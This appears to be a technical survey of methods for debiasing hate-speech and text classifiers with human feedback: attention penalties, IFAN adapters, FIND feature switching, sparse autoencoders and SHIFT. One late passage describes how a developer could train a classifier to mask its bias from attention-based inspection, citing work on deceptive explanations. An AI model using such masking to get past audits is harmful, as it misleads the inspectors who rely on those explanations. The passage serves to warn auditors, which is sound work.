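Some researchers apply the penalty to attention weights, which the model computes anyway. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) does this with BERT and HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 English posts with human rationales. Each layer of BERT has several sets of attention weights, called heads. The method trains a single head in the eighth layer to match the words that at least half of the annotators marked. The marks come from the dataset, so nobody edited the model's own highlights.

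The target is 1 for each marked word, but the method scales the attention weights to add up to 1. If annotators marked both "Muslim" and "vermin", the closest the model could get is 0.5 for each. The loss therefore never reaches zero when a text has more than one marked word, although it still draws attention towards those words. The loss also applies only to posts labelled as offensive or hateful, so the method cannot directly teach the model to ignore "Muslim" in a harmless post such as the bakery sentence.

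Eilertsen and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. Mathew and colleagues' 2021 method also trains attention weights on the human marks. Kim and colleagues' 2022 method trains the model first to fill in missing marks, then to detect hate speech. Each fairness measure in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic post above a random normal one. The false-alarm measure compares normal posts that mention a group with toxic posts that do not, and the missed-hate measure compares toxic posts that mention a group with normal posts that do not.

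| Measure (higher is better) | Plain BERT | Mathew and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Eilertsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over three classes | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Overlap of highlights with human marks | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Fairness when all posts mention groups | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| Fairness, false alarms | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.718 |
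| Fairness, missed hate | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.854 | 0.835 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.417 |

The new method's highlights matched human marks far better than those of the other methods. It also did well on missed hate, which is consistent with its learning only from the marks on offensive and hateful posts. Its false-alarm score was close to plain BERT's and below those of the two earlier methods. The low score on posts that all mention groups probably has little to do with the marks, because it stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 whether the penalty was zero or very strong.

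The highlights became more plausible without clearly becoming more faithful. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower than for plain BERT, although sufficiency was better. On a Portuguese dataset, overlap with human marks rose from 0 to 0.72, but comprehensiveness was 0.45, compared with 0.91 for LIME highlights on the same kind of model without the penalty.

Of the four classifiers compared, Kim and colleagues' had the best F1 and fairness scores, but its highlights overlapped with human marks hardly more than plain BERT's did. An annotator who judged the classifiers by their highlights would have chosen Eilertsen and colleagues' instead.

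## Storing edits in adapter layers: the IFAN platform

Retraining a whole model on people's edits spreads the correction across all its weights, so a developer can undo it only by restoring a saved copy. *IFAN* (Mosca, Dementieva and colleagues, 2023) describes a web platform that keeps the correction separate. The platform leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged and trains adapters, small extra layers that a developer can switch off.

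### What an adapter computes

An adapter slightly changes each token's vector on its way through the transformer's layers. IFAN uses a design from Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*:

*h*′ = *h* + *U* × ψ(*D* × *h*)

Here *h* is the incoming vector. *D* compresses it into a shorter vector, ψ applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and *U* expands the result back to the original length.

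Suppose *h* is (1.0, 0.5), *D* picks out the first number, and *U* multiplies it by (−0.6, 0). The adapter adds (−0.6, 0) to *h*, so the next layer receives (0.4, 0.5). If the first number were −1.0, ψ would turn it into zero and *h* would pass through unchanged. An adapter can therefore weaken a signal where it occurs and leave other vectors unchanged, although training may not find such a simple solution.

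The numbers in *D* and *U* start close to zero, so at first the adapter adds almost nothing and the classifier behaves as it did before. Training then changes only the adapters.

An adapter that compresses vectors of length *d* to length *m* has 2*md* + *d* + *m* weights. The BERT model in IFAN's main test uses vectors of 128 numbers. If *m* were 16 (an invented value), each adapter would have 4,240 weights, compared with about 198,000 in one of the model's own layers. A correction therefore requires training and storing few weights, though the computer still has to run the whole model on every training text. Small adapters can also be effective. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.4 by retraining every weight of a large BERT model and 80.0 with adapters, which needed only 3.6% as many trained weights per task.

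Switching off IFAN's adapters restores the original classifier exactly, because the classifier is complete before anyone adds adapters. Houlsby and colleagues instead trained the final classification layer together with the adapters, and removing all the adapters reduced accuracy on one task to 37%, the same as always guessing the most common answer.

However, the switch undoes every edit at once. If 40 edits have shaped the same adapter weights, no particular weight belongs to the edit about "Muslim". To remove only that edit, a developer would have to delete it from the stored feedback and retrain the adapters.

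### One correction, from highlight to adapter

An annotator can type in a text, such as "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery", draw a random one from the dataset, or ask for one that the model got wrong. IFAN shows the predicted label and the model's confidence, and the annotator can correct the label. It also computes LIME scores and highlights the words that score above 0.1. This threshold is meant to filter out weak associations, but it can also hide evidence that is spread across many words. Eight words with scores of 0.09 would add up to 0.72, but none of them would be highlighted. A second panel gives a global word list for each label.

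The annotator removes the highlight from "Muslim" and submits the edit, which IFAN stores in a database. Later, the software trains the adapters on the stored edits.

IFAN uses the edited fragments as short training texts, whereas XMD penalizes attribution scores. Mosca and colleagues do not explain how a removed word gets its label, but the obvious choice here would be to label the one-word text "Muslim" as "non-toxic". Such a fragment has no context, so training on it cannot show the model when the word should still affect the prediction.

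The platform has three levels of access.

| Access level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| No login | Try out texts and see predictions and explanations, but not influence the model |
| Annotator | Also draw texts from the dataset and submit feedback |
| Developer | Also manage models, datasets and accounts, and compare a model before and after feedback |

The restrictions matter because an edit changes the model for everyone. *InterFair* (2022), which also accepts user feedback, does not keep users' changes, so neither hostile edits nor useful corrections affect anyone else.

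### The hate-speech case study

Mosca and colleagues tested IFAN on the HateXplain dataset, which Eilertsen and colleagues also used. They reduced its labels to "toxic" and "non-toxic", trained a small BERT classifier, and tried to make it less biased on posts about Jewish people.

They chose 24 posts the classifier had misclassified, 12 with the highest confidence and 12 with the lowest. Three annotators edited the highlights, which produced 40 n-grams (words or short phrases). The researchers repeated these to make 120 training samples and mixed them with 500 original posts, half of them toxic. For comparison, they also trained adapters on the feedback alone.

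| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision on the Jewish target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Most confident errors, feedback alone | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Most confident errors, mixed with original posts | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Least confident errors, feedback alone | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Least confident errors, mixed with original posts | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

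When the researchers trained the classifier only on feedback about its most confident errors, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.31. Random guessing would have done better if the test set has similar numbers of toxic and non-toxic posts. Mixing in original posts prevented the drop, and precision on the target group rose from 0.95 to 0.97.

### Why short fragments cause forgetting

Researchers call this kind of collapse catastrophic forgetting. *Using Bottleneck Adapters to Identify Cancer in Clinical Notes under Low-Resource Constraints* (2022) warns that it can happen when developers retrain a whole model on too little data or on data unlike what it learned from. Forty short fragments are too little data, and they are also unlike the text the model learned from.

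Freezing the original weights did not prevent it. Houlsby and colleagues claim that their method gives a model perfect memory of earlier tasks, because each task has its own adapters and the shared weights never change. IFAN's adapters, by contrast, work on the same task as the original classifier, and every post passes through them. The frozen weights still contain the old knowledge, but the adapters can distort its effect on every prediction until someone switches them off.

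Training on feedback alone rewards any change that gives the fragments the right labels. An adapter could label the one-word text "Muslim" correctly equally well by learning that the word is not evidence of hate, that every short text is harmless, or that every text is harmless.

Adding original posts rules out the worst of these solutions. If the adapter labeled every text harmless, it would now mislabel 250 toxic posts, and the loss would rise sharply. A narrower change is the easiest way to fit both the fragments and the posts.

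Correcting confident errors probably did more damage because it requires a larger change to the model. The classifier computes a score and converts it into a probability. A confidence of 0.97 corresponds to a score of about 3.5, which has to drop below zero for the label to change. The 12 most confident errors had scores between about 0.7 and 3.5, while the 12 least confident had scores of at most 0.3. A change large enough to reverse the most confident errors can easily also reverse correct predictions that depend on the same words.

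Mixing in original posts could also undo the edits. The 500 posts come from the data from which the classifier learned its shortcuts, so toxic posts that mention Jewish people could lead it to associate the group's name with toxicity again. Adding more original posts increases this risk, but with too few the classifier may forget what it learned before. Mosca and colleagues found no clear pattern that developers could use to decide how much feedback to collect, how long to train or what ratio to use.

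Their plots show that, with mixing, the model's confidence changed sharply on the posts that had received feedback and only slightly on others. This is good evidence that mixing limits side effects, but weaker evidence that the correction spreads to new posts with the same problem, which is what an annotator would want.

### How much debiasing the results show

Mosca and colleagues conclude that IFAN effectively debiases a hate-speech classifier. Their evidence is a 0.02 gain in precision on one group, from a BERT model with only two layers. The results table has no confidence intervals, and adapter training can vary between runs. Houlsby and colleagues found adapter training unstable enough on GLUE that they trained each model five times and kept the best.

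The paper also does not compare these adapters with ones trained on the 500 original posts alone, so some or all of the gain could have come from extra training on those posts rather than from the annotators' feedback.

IFAN shows annotators misclassified texts from the test set, and the paper does not say whether the researchers removed the 24 edited posts before measuring the results. Suppose the original classifier flagged 200 posts about Jewish people, 10 of them wrongly. Correcting four of those 10 would raise precision from 0.95 to 0.97. The sample of confident errors included six false alarms, so corrections to the edited posts could account for the whole gain.

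Precision on the group is also a poor measure of bias without recall, because a classifier can raise its precision by flagging fewer posts. In an invented test set with 115 toxic posts about Jewish people, a classifier that flags 100 posts and gets 95 right has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.83. If it then flags only 67 and gets 65 right, its precision rises to 0.97, but its recall drops to 0.57 because it misses 50 toxic posts instead of 20.

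Recall is especially relevant here because 16 of the 24 edited posts were toxic posts that the classifier had missed. Most of the feedback therefore addressed a kind of error that the study's group measure, precision, does not cover. Precision on the group was also well above overall precision (0.95 against 0.80) before anyone gave feedback, so by this measure the classifier had no obvious bias to fix. It may still have been biased, because a classifier that flags every mention of Jewish people will have high precision on the group if nearly all the test posts about them are toxic.

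Mosca and colleagues do not report the false-alarm and missed-hate measures from the comparison of attention methods, though these are better than the measures they report. *HateXplain* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, already included them, and researchers still use them, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

### What the annotators had to correct

The paper's appendix lists the 24 posts, and some are real versions of the bakery sentence. One asks how long Jews would be a majority in Israel, and the classifier was 88% confident that it was toxic. The most confident false alarm, at 97%, was a post whose writer says that being called a certain slur for Jews is not an insult. This post is a hard case for IFAN because if an annotator removes the highlight from the slur and the software turns the slur into a one-word text labeled harmless, the classifier learns that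 the slur itself is harmless.

Many readers would dispute the labels on other posts. One "non-toxic" post suggests that Jews would stage a terrorist attack and blame Arabs if people stopped buying from them. Another describes the Talmud as a forbidden book that non-Jews, whom it compares to cattle, may not read. Both seem hostile and repeat familiar conspiracy theories. The classifier flagged them, and the study counted this as an error.

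An annotator who accepts the dataset's labels would therefore have to mark the evidence of hostility as irrelevant. Training on those edits makes the classifier more likely to let similar posts through, and this may count as an improvement on a test that uses labels from the same dataset. The two disputed posts matter because people edited only eight false alarms, whereas they would have little effect among thousands of training examples.

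### A larger model

Mosca and colleagues also tried the method on a version of BLOOM, an open language model, with 560 million parameters.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on the Jewish target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLOOM | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| BLOOM with feedback | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

They present this as an improvement because F1 rose both overall and on the target group, but overall recall fell from 0.70 to 0.58. If the figures refer to the toxic class, the classifier went from missing 30 of every 100 toxic posts to missing 42. A moderator might accept that to get fewer false alarms, but not if the priority was catching abuse.

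The F1 figures are also hard to interpret. The harmonic mean of the printed precision and recall rises from 0.51 to 0.53 after feedback, so the overall gain would be 0.02 instead of 0.03. Averaging over classes could explain the difference, but the paper does not describe the calculation. Even after feedback, BLOOM did far worse than the two-layer BERT, so this test shows little about correcting a large model that already works well.

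### The user study and later work

Nine people tried the platform and rated it from 1 to 5. Three had no background in computer science, three were computer scientists, and three were experts in machine learning and language processing. The average rating was 3.88 for the local explanations, 3.2 for the global explanations and 3.33 for overall usability. Testers complained about waiting times, a sometimes misleading interface for marking words, and being limited to one form of explanation and feedback.

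Mosca and colleagues conclude that people with different backgrounds were comfortable using IFAN. But the averages combine all three groups, so they don't show how the laymen rated it, and three people would be too few to draw a conclusion from anyway. The study also measured opinions rather than corrections. The case study measured corrections, but Mosca and colleagues do not say whether its three annotators had any training in machine learning. So neither study shows that non-experts can repair a classifier with IFAN.

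There appears to be no later experiment with IFAN's edit-and-retrain loop. *InterroLang* (2023), a system that explains models through dialogue, cites IFAN but does not repeat its tests. The closest thing to a follow-up is the first author's doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI for the Human-Centric Development of NLP Models* (2024). In it, Mosca reprints the case study's results and concludes more cautiously that feedback can bring a model into line with people's reasoning but rarely improves performance on standard measures. In the slides for the 2023 conference talk, Mosca and colleagues also warn that in most cases a model "won't get much better in performance", but add that it will agree more with people where they gave feedback.

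## Letting annotators switch off learned features

IFAN has one switch for all its edits. Another method shows people individual learned features, which are patterns the model detects internally, and lets them switch off each one separately for every text.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) developed this method in *FIND* for convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern detectors along a text. They wanted to avoid changes that help individual texts but together make the classifier worse, which can happen when people correct one prediction at a time.

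### How a word cloud becomes a switch

FIND's classifiers have 30 detectors, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each detector outputs a number for the phrase it matches best in a text, and these 30 numbers are the features, *f*. The last layer turns them into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*Wf* + *b*)

*W* contains a weight for each pair of class and feature, and *b* contains a constant for each class. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

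For each feature, the software collects the phrases that activated it in the training texts and shows them as a word cloud, with the phrases that activated it most strongly in the largest type. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowdworkers look at each cloud and choose the class it suggests, or answer that it could be either. If the majority doesn't choose the class that the feature supports in *W*, the software disables the feature. The workers don't need to know how the network uses the feature.

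The switch is a second matrix, *Q*, with the same shape as *W*:

*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of *W* by the matching entry of *Q*. Every entry of *Q* starts at 1, and setting a feature's column to 0 removes that feature's influence on all classes. The software then retrains the last layer on the original training data, while the detectors and *Q* stay fixed.

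Suppose one feature responds to "my muslim neighbours" in the bakery sentence with a value of 2.0, and another responds to "run the bakery" with a value of 1.0. The first has a weight of 1.0 for hate, the second a weight of 0.6 for harmless, and all other weights are zero. The scores are then 2.0 for hate and 0.6 for harmless, so the probability of hate is 0.80. If an annotator switches off the first feature, the hate score falls to 0 and the probability of hate drops to 0.35, even before retraining.

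### Whether crowdworkers can judge the clouds

In a feasibility test, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used small training sets, of 500 restaurant reviews and 100 product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others poor. They scored each feature from crowdworkers' answers and sorted the features into a top, middle and bottom ten. They then disabled one group at a time and measured macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, averaged over three training runs.

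| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Disabling the features that workers rated highest hurt performance the most, so the workers could tell useful features from poor ones. However, removing the poor ones helped little. F1 on restaurant reviews rose by 0.011, well within the variation between runs, and F1 on product reviews fell slightly.

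The ratings were less informative for another type of network, which reads text word by word in both directions. On restaurant reviews, disabling its ten middle-rated features lowered F1 from 0.799 to 0.785, while disabling the ten top-rated ones barely changed it. The researchers suspect that their word clouds misrepresented these features.

### Gender bias in biographies and abuse detection

The next experiment tested whether people could remove gender bias from classifiers. One set sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, and another detected abusive tweets. Workers were told not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class, so they were fixing a known bug.

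The researchers measured bias by comparing the false-positive rate on all texts with the rates on texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then adding the two differences. If the overall rate is 10%, and the rates are 8% for texts that mention men and 25% for texts that mention women, the gap is 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. They calculated a false-negative gap the same way.

| Classifier | Features disabled, out of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
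|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowdworkers' choices | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator's choices | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, crowdworkers' choices | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, one annotator's choices | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowdworkers' choices more than halved the false-negative gap on biographies but widened both the false-negative and false-positive gaps on abuse detection. Many features responded to phrases that mixed gender with real evidence for the label, such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". Workers had good reason to call the word clouds for these features relevant, so the features stayed on.

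The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained gendered words, even if the phrases also contained real evidence. This reduced both gaps on both tasks, but F1 on abuse detection fell by four points. A program with a list of gendered words could probably apply the same rule, so these results provide little evidence about the value of human judgement.

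The good results that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report for FIND on gender bias in abuse detection therefore fit the single annotator's choices but not the crowdworkers'.

### Tests on changed data

FIND had its clearest success with classifiers trained on the atheist and Christian newsgroup posts. Workers judged these classifiers and disabled an average of 14.3 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Many prominent words for atheism had been names of people in the newsgroup, such as Keith and Schneider, which don't help classify text outside it.

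The gains were small for classifiers trained to judge the sentiment of clothing reviews. Workers disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products. Most of the original features were already relevant, so the workers had little to fix.

### Sparse autoencoders: features for language models

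FIND becomes laborious on larger models. With ten workers per feature, 30 features require 300 answers, while the 768 features in the final layer of a standard BERT model would require 7,680. A single transformer feature also tends to respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes its word cloud hard to read.

A sparse autoencoder addresses the second problem. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, the vectors inside it, from a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time:

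*h* = *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *e*

Here *h* is the activation vector for one token, *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, *d*ⱼ is the direction that the feature adds to the vector, *b* is a constant, and *e* is the part of *h* that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training rewards a small *e* and few active features. The software can describe each feature by the tokens that activate it. Switching a feature off sets its *z*ⱼ to 0.

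For example, if *b* is zero and the token "Muslim" has a feature of strength 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), another of strength 1 in the direction (1, 0), and an error of (0.1, −0.1), then *h* is (2.3, 1.5). Switching off the first feature leaves (1.1, −0.1). The error stays in the vector, along with any part of the shortcut it contains.

### SHIFT: removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features in a repair method called SHIFT. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model that was very small even for 2024. Their autoencoders had 64 features for every number in an activation vector, far too many for a person to inspect. They therefore estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy, using a method based on integrated gradients, and kept the 67 features with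 the largest effects.

The training biographies described only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Relabelling them could not have shown the classifier whether to learn gender or occupation. The researchers read the texts that most strongly activated each feature and the words whose probabilities changed when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to occupation and removed them.

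The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should predict it with about 50% accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Occupation accuracy for the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
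| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels, which developers often don't have.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance. But the researchers judged the features themselves, and they had built the training set around gender and knew what to look for. They separately asked "crowdworkers" to rate how interpretable features were. The features most important to the occupation task scored 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the model's individual neurons. These crowdworkers were machine-learning researchers from an online group interested in AI safety, so their ratings don't show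 what a lay person would understand.

Later work has often removed the person from this process. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test for autoencoders, in which software chooses the features to remove. Removing them narrows the gap between the biased classifier and an ideal one, and the score is the fraction of the gap closed. For SHIFT before retraining, that would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which rate a language model's answers. It compares pairs of answers that differ in style to find features related to formatting, then suppresses those features without anyone reading them.

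### Missing and misleading features

An annotator can switch off a shortcut only if the autoencoder has a feature for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many features autoencoders recover from artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. A classifier's bias against a small group that texts seldom mention could easily be among the features they miss.

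A sensible-looking word list for a feature is also weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a pattern the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which some parts were kept at or near random values. These versions scored almost as high on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly higher on a test of editing the model (0.73 against 0.72).

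A larger autoencoder gives people more features to read and creates other problems. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists feature splitting, in which one concept breaks into several narrower features, and feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one. An annotator might switch off a feature for religious groups without realizing that a separate feature for "Muslim" was still on.

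Editing a few features may also have no visible effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to change which verb form a model preferred by copying the values of five features from another sentence. With standard autoencoders, this failed on all 512 test sentences for GPT-2 and all 264 for Pythia-160M. With two modified autoencoders, it succeeded on 9% and 7% of the GPT-2 sentences. These results don't contradict SHIFT, which removed 55 features, but they suggest that switching off a single feature often won't be enough.

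Simpler methods may work as well as sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple methods without them achieved similar results. The paper also notes that SHIFT and similar successes each examine a single example, and that their comparisons vary in rigour. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The team decided to deprioritise basic research on autoencoders. Both studies weaken the case for building a tool around autoencoder features, though neither tested whether people can repair a model by reading them.

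### Who has read the features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a viewer that comes close to what an annotator would need, although it does not let users change the model. The viewer ranks features by the classifier's errors. To find the bakery bug, a user could ask for the features whose texts the model most often classifies as hateful when the true label is harmless. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders tried the viewer for half an hour. They liked the rankings, but some found features they could not interpret. They also wanted to see whole texts, because a few words around the highlighted token did not always explain why a feature had responded.

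Other studies have used similar readers. The participants were 12 computer-science students with some knowledge of autoencoders in *ConceptViz* (2025), 24 AI experts in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), and two interpretability researchers in *From Input to Output* (2026).

*C²R* (2026) comes closest to a test with lay people. Three annotators, recruited at a university and described only as having high-school-level English, each made 450 predictions about when 30 features would activate. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time. The test was meant to check whether the language model could replace human judges, and nobody used the answers to edit a model. FIND (2020), in which crowdworkers worked on small networks, therefore remains the best evidence that lay people can repair a classifier by switching off features.

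### Switching off a feature or striking out a word

As of 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that had tested which way of updating a model suits which task. The main advantage of switching off a feature is that it can affect several related words at once. A feature for Islam might respond to "mosque" and "Ramadan" as well as "Muslim", so switching it off could stop the model from using these words as a shortcut, including those nobody had struck out. Developers can also turn one feature back on without changing the others, although they may need to retrain the last layer again.

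Because switching off a feature affects every text that uses it, it causes harm when the feature contains real evidence. Switching off a feature for Muslims would also weaken the evidence in "Keep Muslims out of the bakery". Kennedy and colleagues' penalty lets a group's name count only in combination with other words, which a switch cannot do. When a feature mixes bias with real evidence, like the one for "these girls are terrible", people have to choose between keeping the bias and losing some ability to detect abuse.

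Sparse autoencoders could ease this choice if they gave the shortcut its own features. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures this with the automatic version of SHIFT, because a shortcut with separate features can be removed without damaging the intended concept. For the bakery bug, there would be one feature for the mere mention of Muslims and another for hostility towards them. An annotator who finds only a mixed feature would do better to leave it on and mark the word in individual sentences, where the context shows whether it should count.

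## Whether a corrected highlight means a corrected model

When an annotator strikes out "Muslim" and the developer retrains the model, the word's highlight usually fades. The annotator may take this to mean that the model relies less on the word, or that it will make fewer mistakes on new texts. Each of these three changes can happen without the others.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery by the mosque" as hateful. The table shows made-up probabilities of hate before the edit and for three possible outcomes of retraining.

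| Model | Highlight on "Muslim" | Full sentence | Without "Muslim" | Without "mosque" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Strong | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Only the highlight changed | None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| The model moved to "mosque" | None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Repaired | None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If only the highlight changed, deleting "Muslim" still lowers the probability by 0.65. If the model now relies on "mosque" instead, it makes the same mistake through a proxy, a word that carries much the same information as the one the annotator struck out. The annotator could easily miss this, because the original bakery sentence doesn't mention a mosque and now gets a harmless probability of 0.15.

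A penalty on "Muslim" can lead a model to use proxies, because it can still lower its task loss by using any other word that predicts the labels. If hateful training posts often mention mosques, the model can use "mosque" instead. This kind of shift may explain why "stayed" became more important in Kennedy and colleagues' classifier after they penalized 25 group names.

### Checking with a method that training did not target

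Explanation regularization often improves out-of-distribution results. Researchers had credited this to models relying more on plausible words, but they had mostly checked this with the same attribution method they used in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a model using one attribution method and then examined it with others.

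The researchers trained BigBird, the transformer in XMD's tests, on about 6,900 sentences from film reviews with stored human rationales. Some versions had a penalty on the attention weights in the top layer, and others had a penalty on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The researchers then measured how well several attribution methods matched the rationales, including DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the whole network and was not used in training. They measured the match as the chance that a word in the rationale scores higher than a word outside it, so random scores would get 50%.

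They also trained "forced" versions, which had to bring the penalty close to its lowest achievable value while learning the task. Each result is a percentage averaged over 15 training runs.

| Penalty | Match, top-layer attention | Match, DecompX | F1, SST (in-distribution) | F1, full film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
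| Rollout | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

With the ordinary penalty on top-layer attention, the attention highlights matched the rationales far better, and F1 rose on all four out-of-distribution datasets. But the match barely changed for DecompX and rose only modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5, for ALTI, another method that covers all the layers. The model may therefore have improved for some reason other than relying on more sensible words.

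Attention in the top layer is easy to change without changing what the model relies on, because the lower layers have already mixed the words' vectors. Suppose the vector for "neighbours" draws 80% of its content from "Muslim" in a lower layer, and the top layer puts 90% of its attention on "neighbours" and none on "Muslim". The top-layer highlight leaves "Muslim" blank, but a simplified rollout multiplies the weights from the two layers and gives it 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A penalty on rollout therefore restricts the lower layers as well.

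The forced rollout version relied more on the marked words, as its DecompX score of 81.3 shows, but its F1 fell on every dataset, including the one it was trained for. Forcing a match with a gradient-based method did even more damage, lowering F1 on full film reviews to 75.8. Across individual training runs, a closer match with human rationales did not predict better out-of-distribution F1.

So plausible words do not seem to explain the gains. Ferreira and colleagues point instead to fewer bad runs. On full film reviews, the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points without a penalty and 2.4 with the ordinary attention penalty. Part of XMD's largest gain could also have come from a poor starting run, since its unpenalized classifier scored only 82.0% on film reviews.

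The study shows that a better-looking highlight and a better test score can occur together without the first having caused the second. It doesn't show that a penalty can never remove a shortcut, because it covers only one model and one task, sentiment classification, which has no single known shortcut like "Muslim". In Kennedy and colleagues' own tests, their penalty more than halved false alarms on news articles.

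### Hiding a shortcut on purpose

A developer could exploit the same weakness to get a biased classifier past an inspection. The developer would train a copy on the original classifier's predictions, with a penalty on the attention that group names receive. The copy would learn the bias from those predictions, but the penalty would keep "Muslim" from being highlighted. To an inspector who looked only at attention highlights, the classifier would appear to ignore religion.

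Developers can train models to give sensitive features low importance and so mask biased predictions, as shown by work cited in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), including *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020). Explanations can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the version with forced attention had the most human-looking attention of the versions in the table, but its F1 on SST was almost the same as the unpenalized model's, and according to DecompX it matched humans no better.

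### Why human reasons often help less than expected

By 2021, several research groups had trained models on thousands of human explanations and found little or no improvement. To find out why, Hase and Bansal (2021) built an artificial task in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* Each text was a sequence of 20 numbers, and the label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often. The pair to compare varied with a code at the start of the sequence, and an explanation listed the possible pairs for that code.

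With 5,000 training sequences and no explanations, a transformer got less than 65% right. It got over 98% right when software found explanations from related training sequences and added them to the input. With ten times as many sequences and still no explanations, it got only 87% right. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy far more than extra labels, at least on a task designed to need them.

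The same method brought no significant improvement on three real datasets, where the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. Hase and Bansal suggest that these datasets fail at least one of six conditions:

- The explanation helps the model infer something it could not infer as well from the text alone.
- The explanation is also relevant to other texts.
- Some easily recognized feature links the explanation to those texts.
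- The model can learn to interpret the explanation.
- The classifier works reasonably well before the retrieval software starts to learn.
- The retrieval software works reasonably well before the classifier starts to learn.
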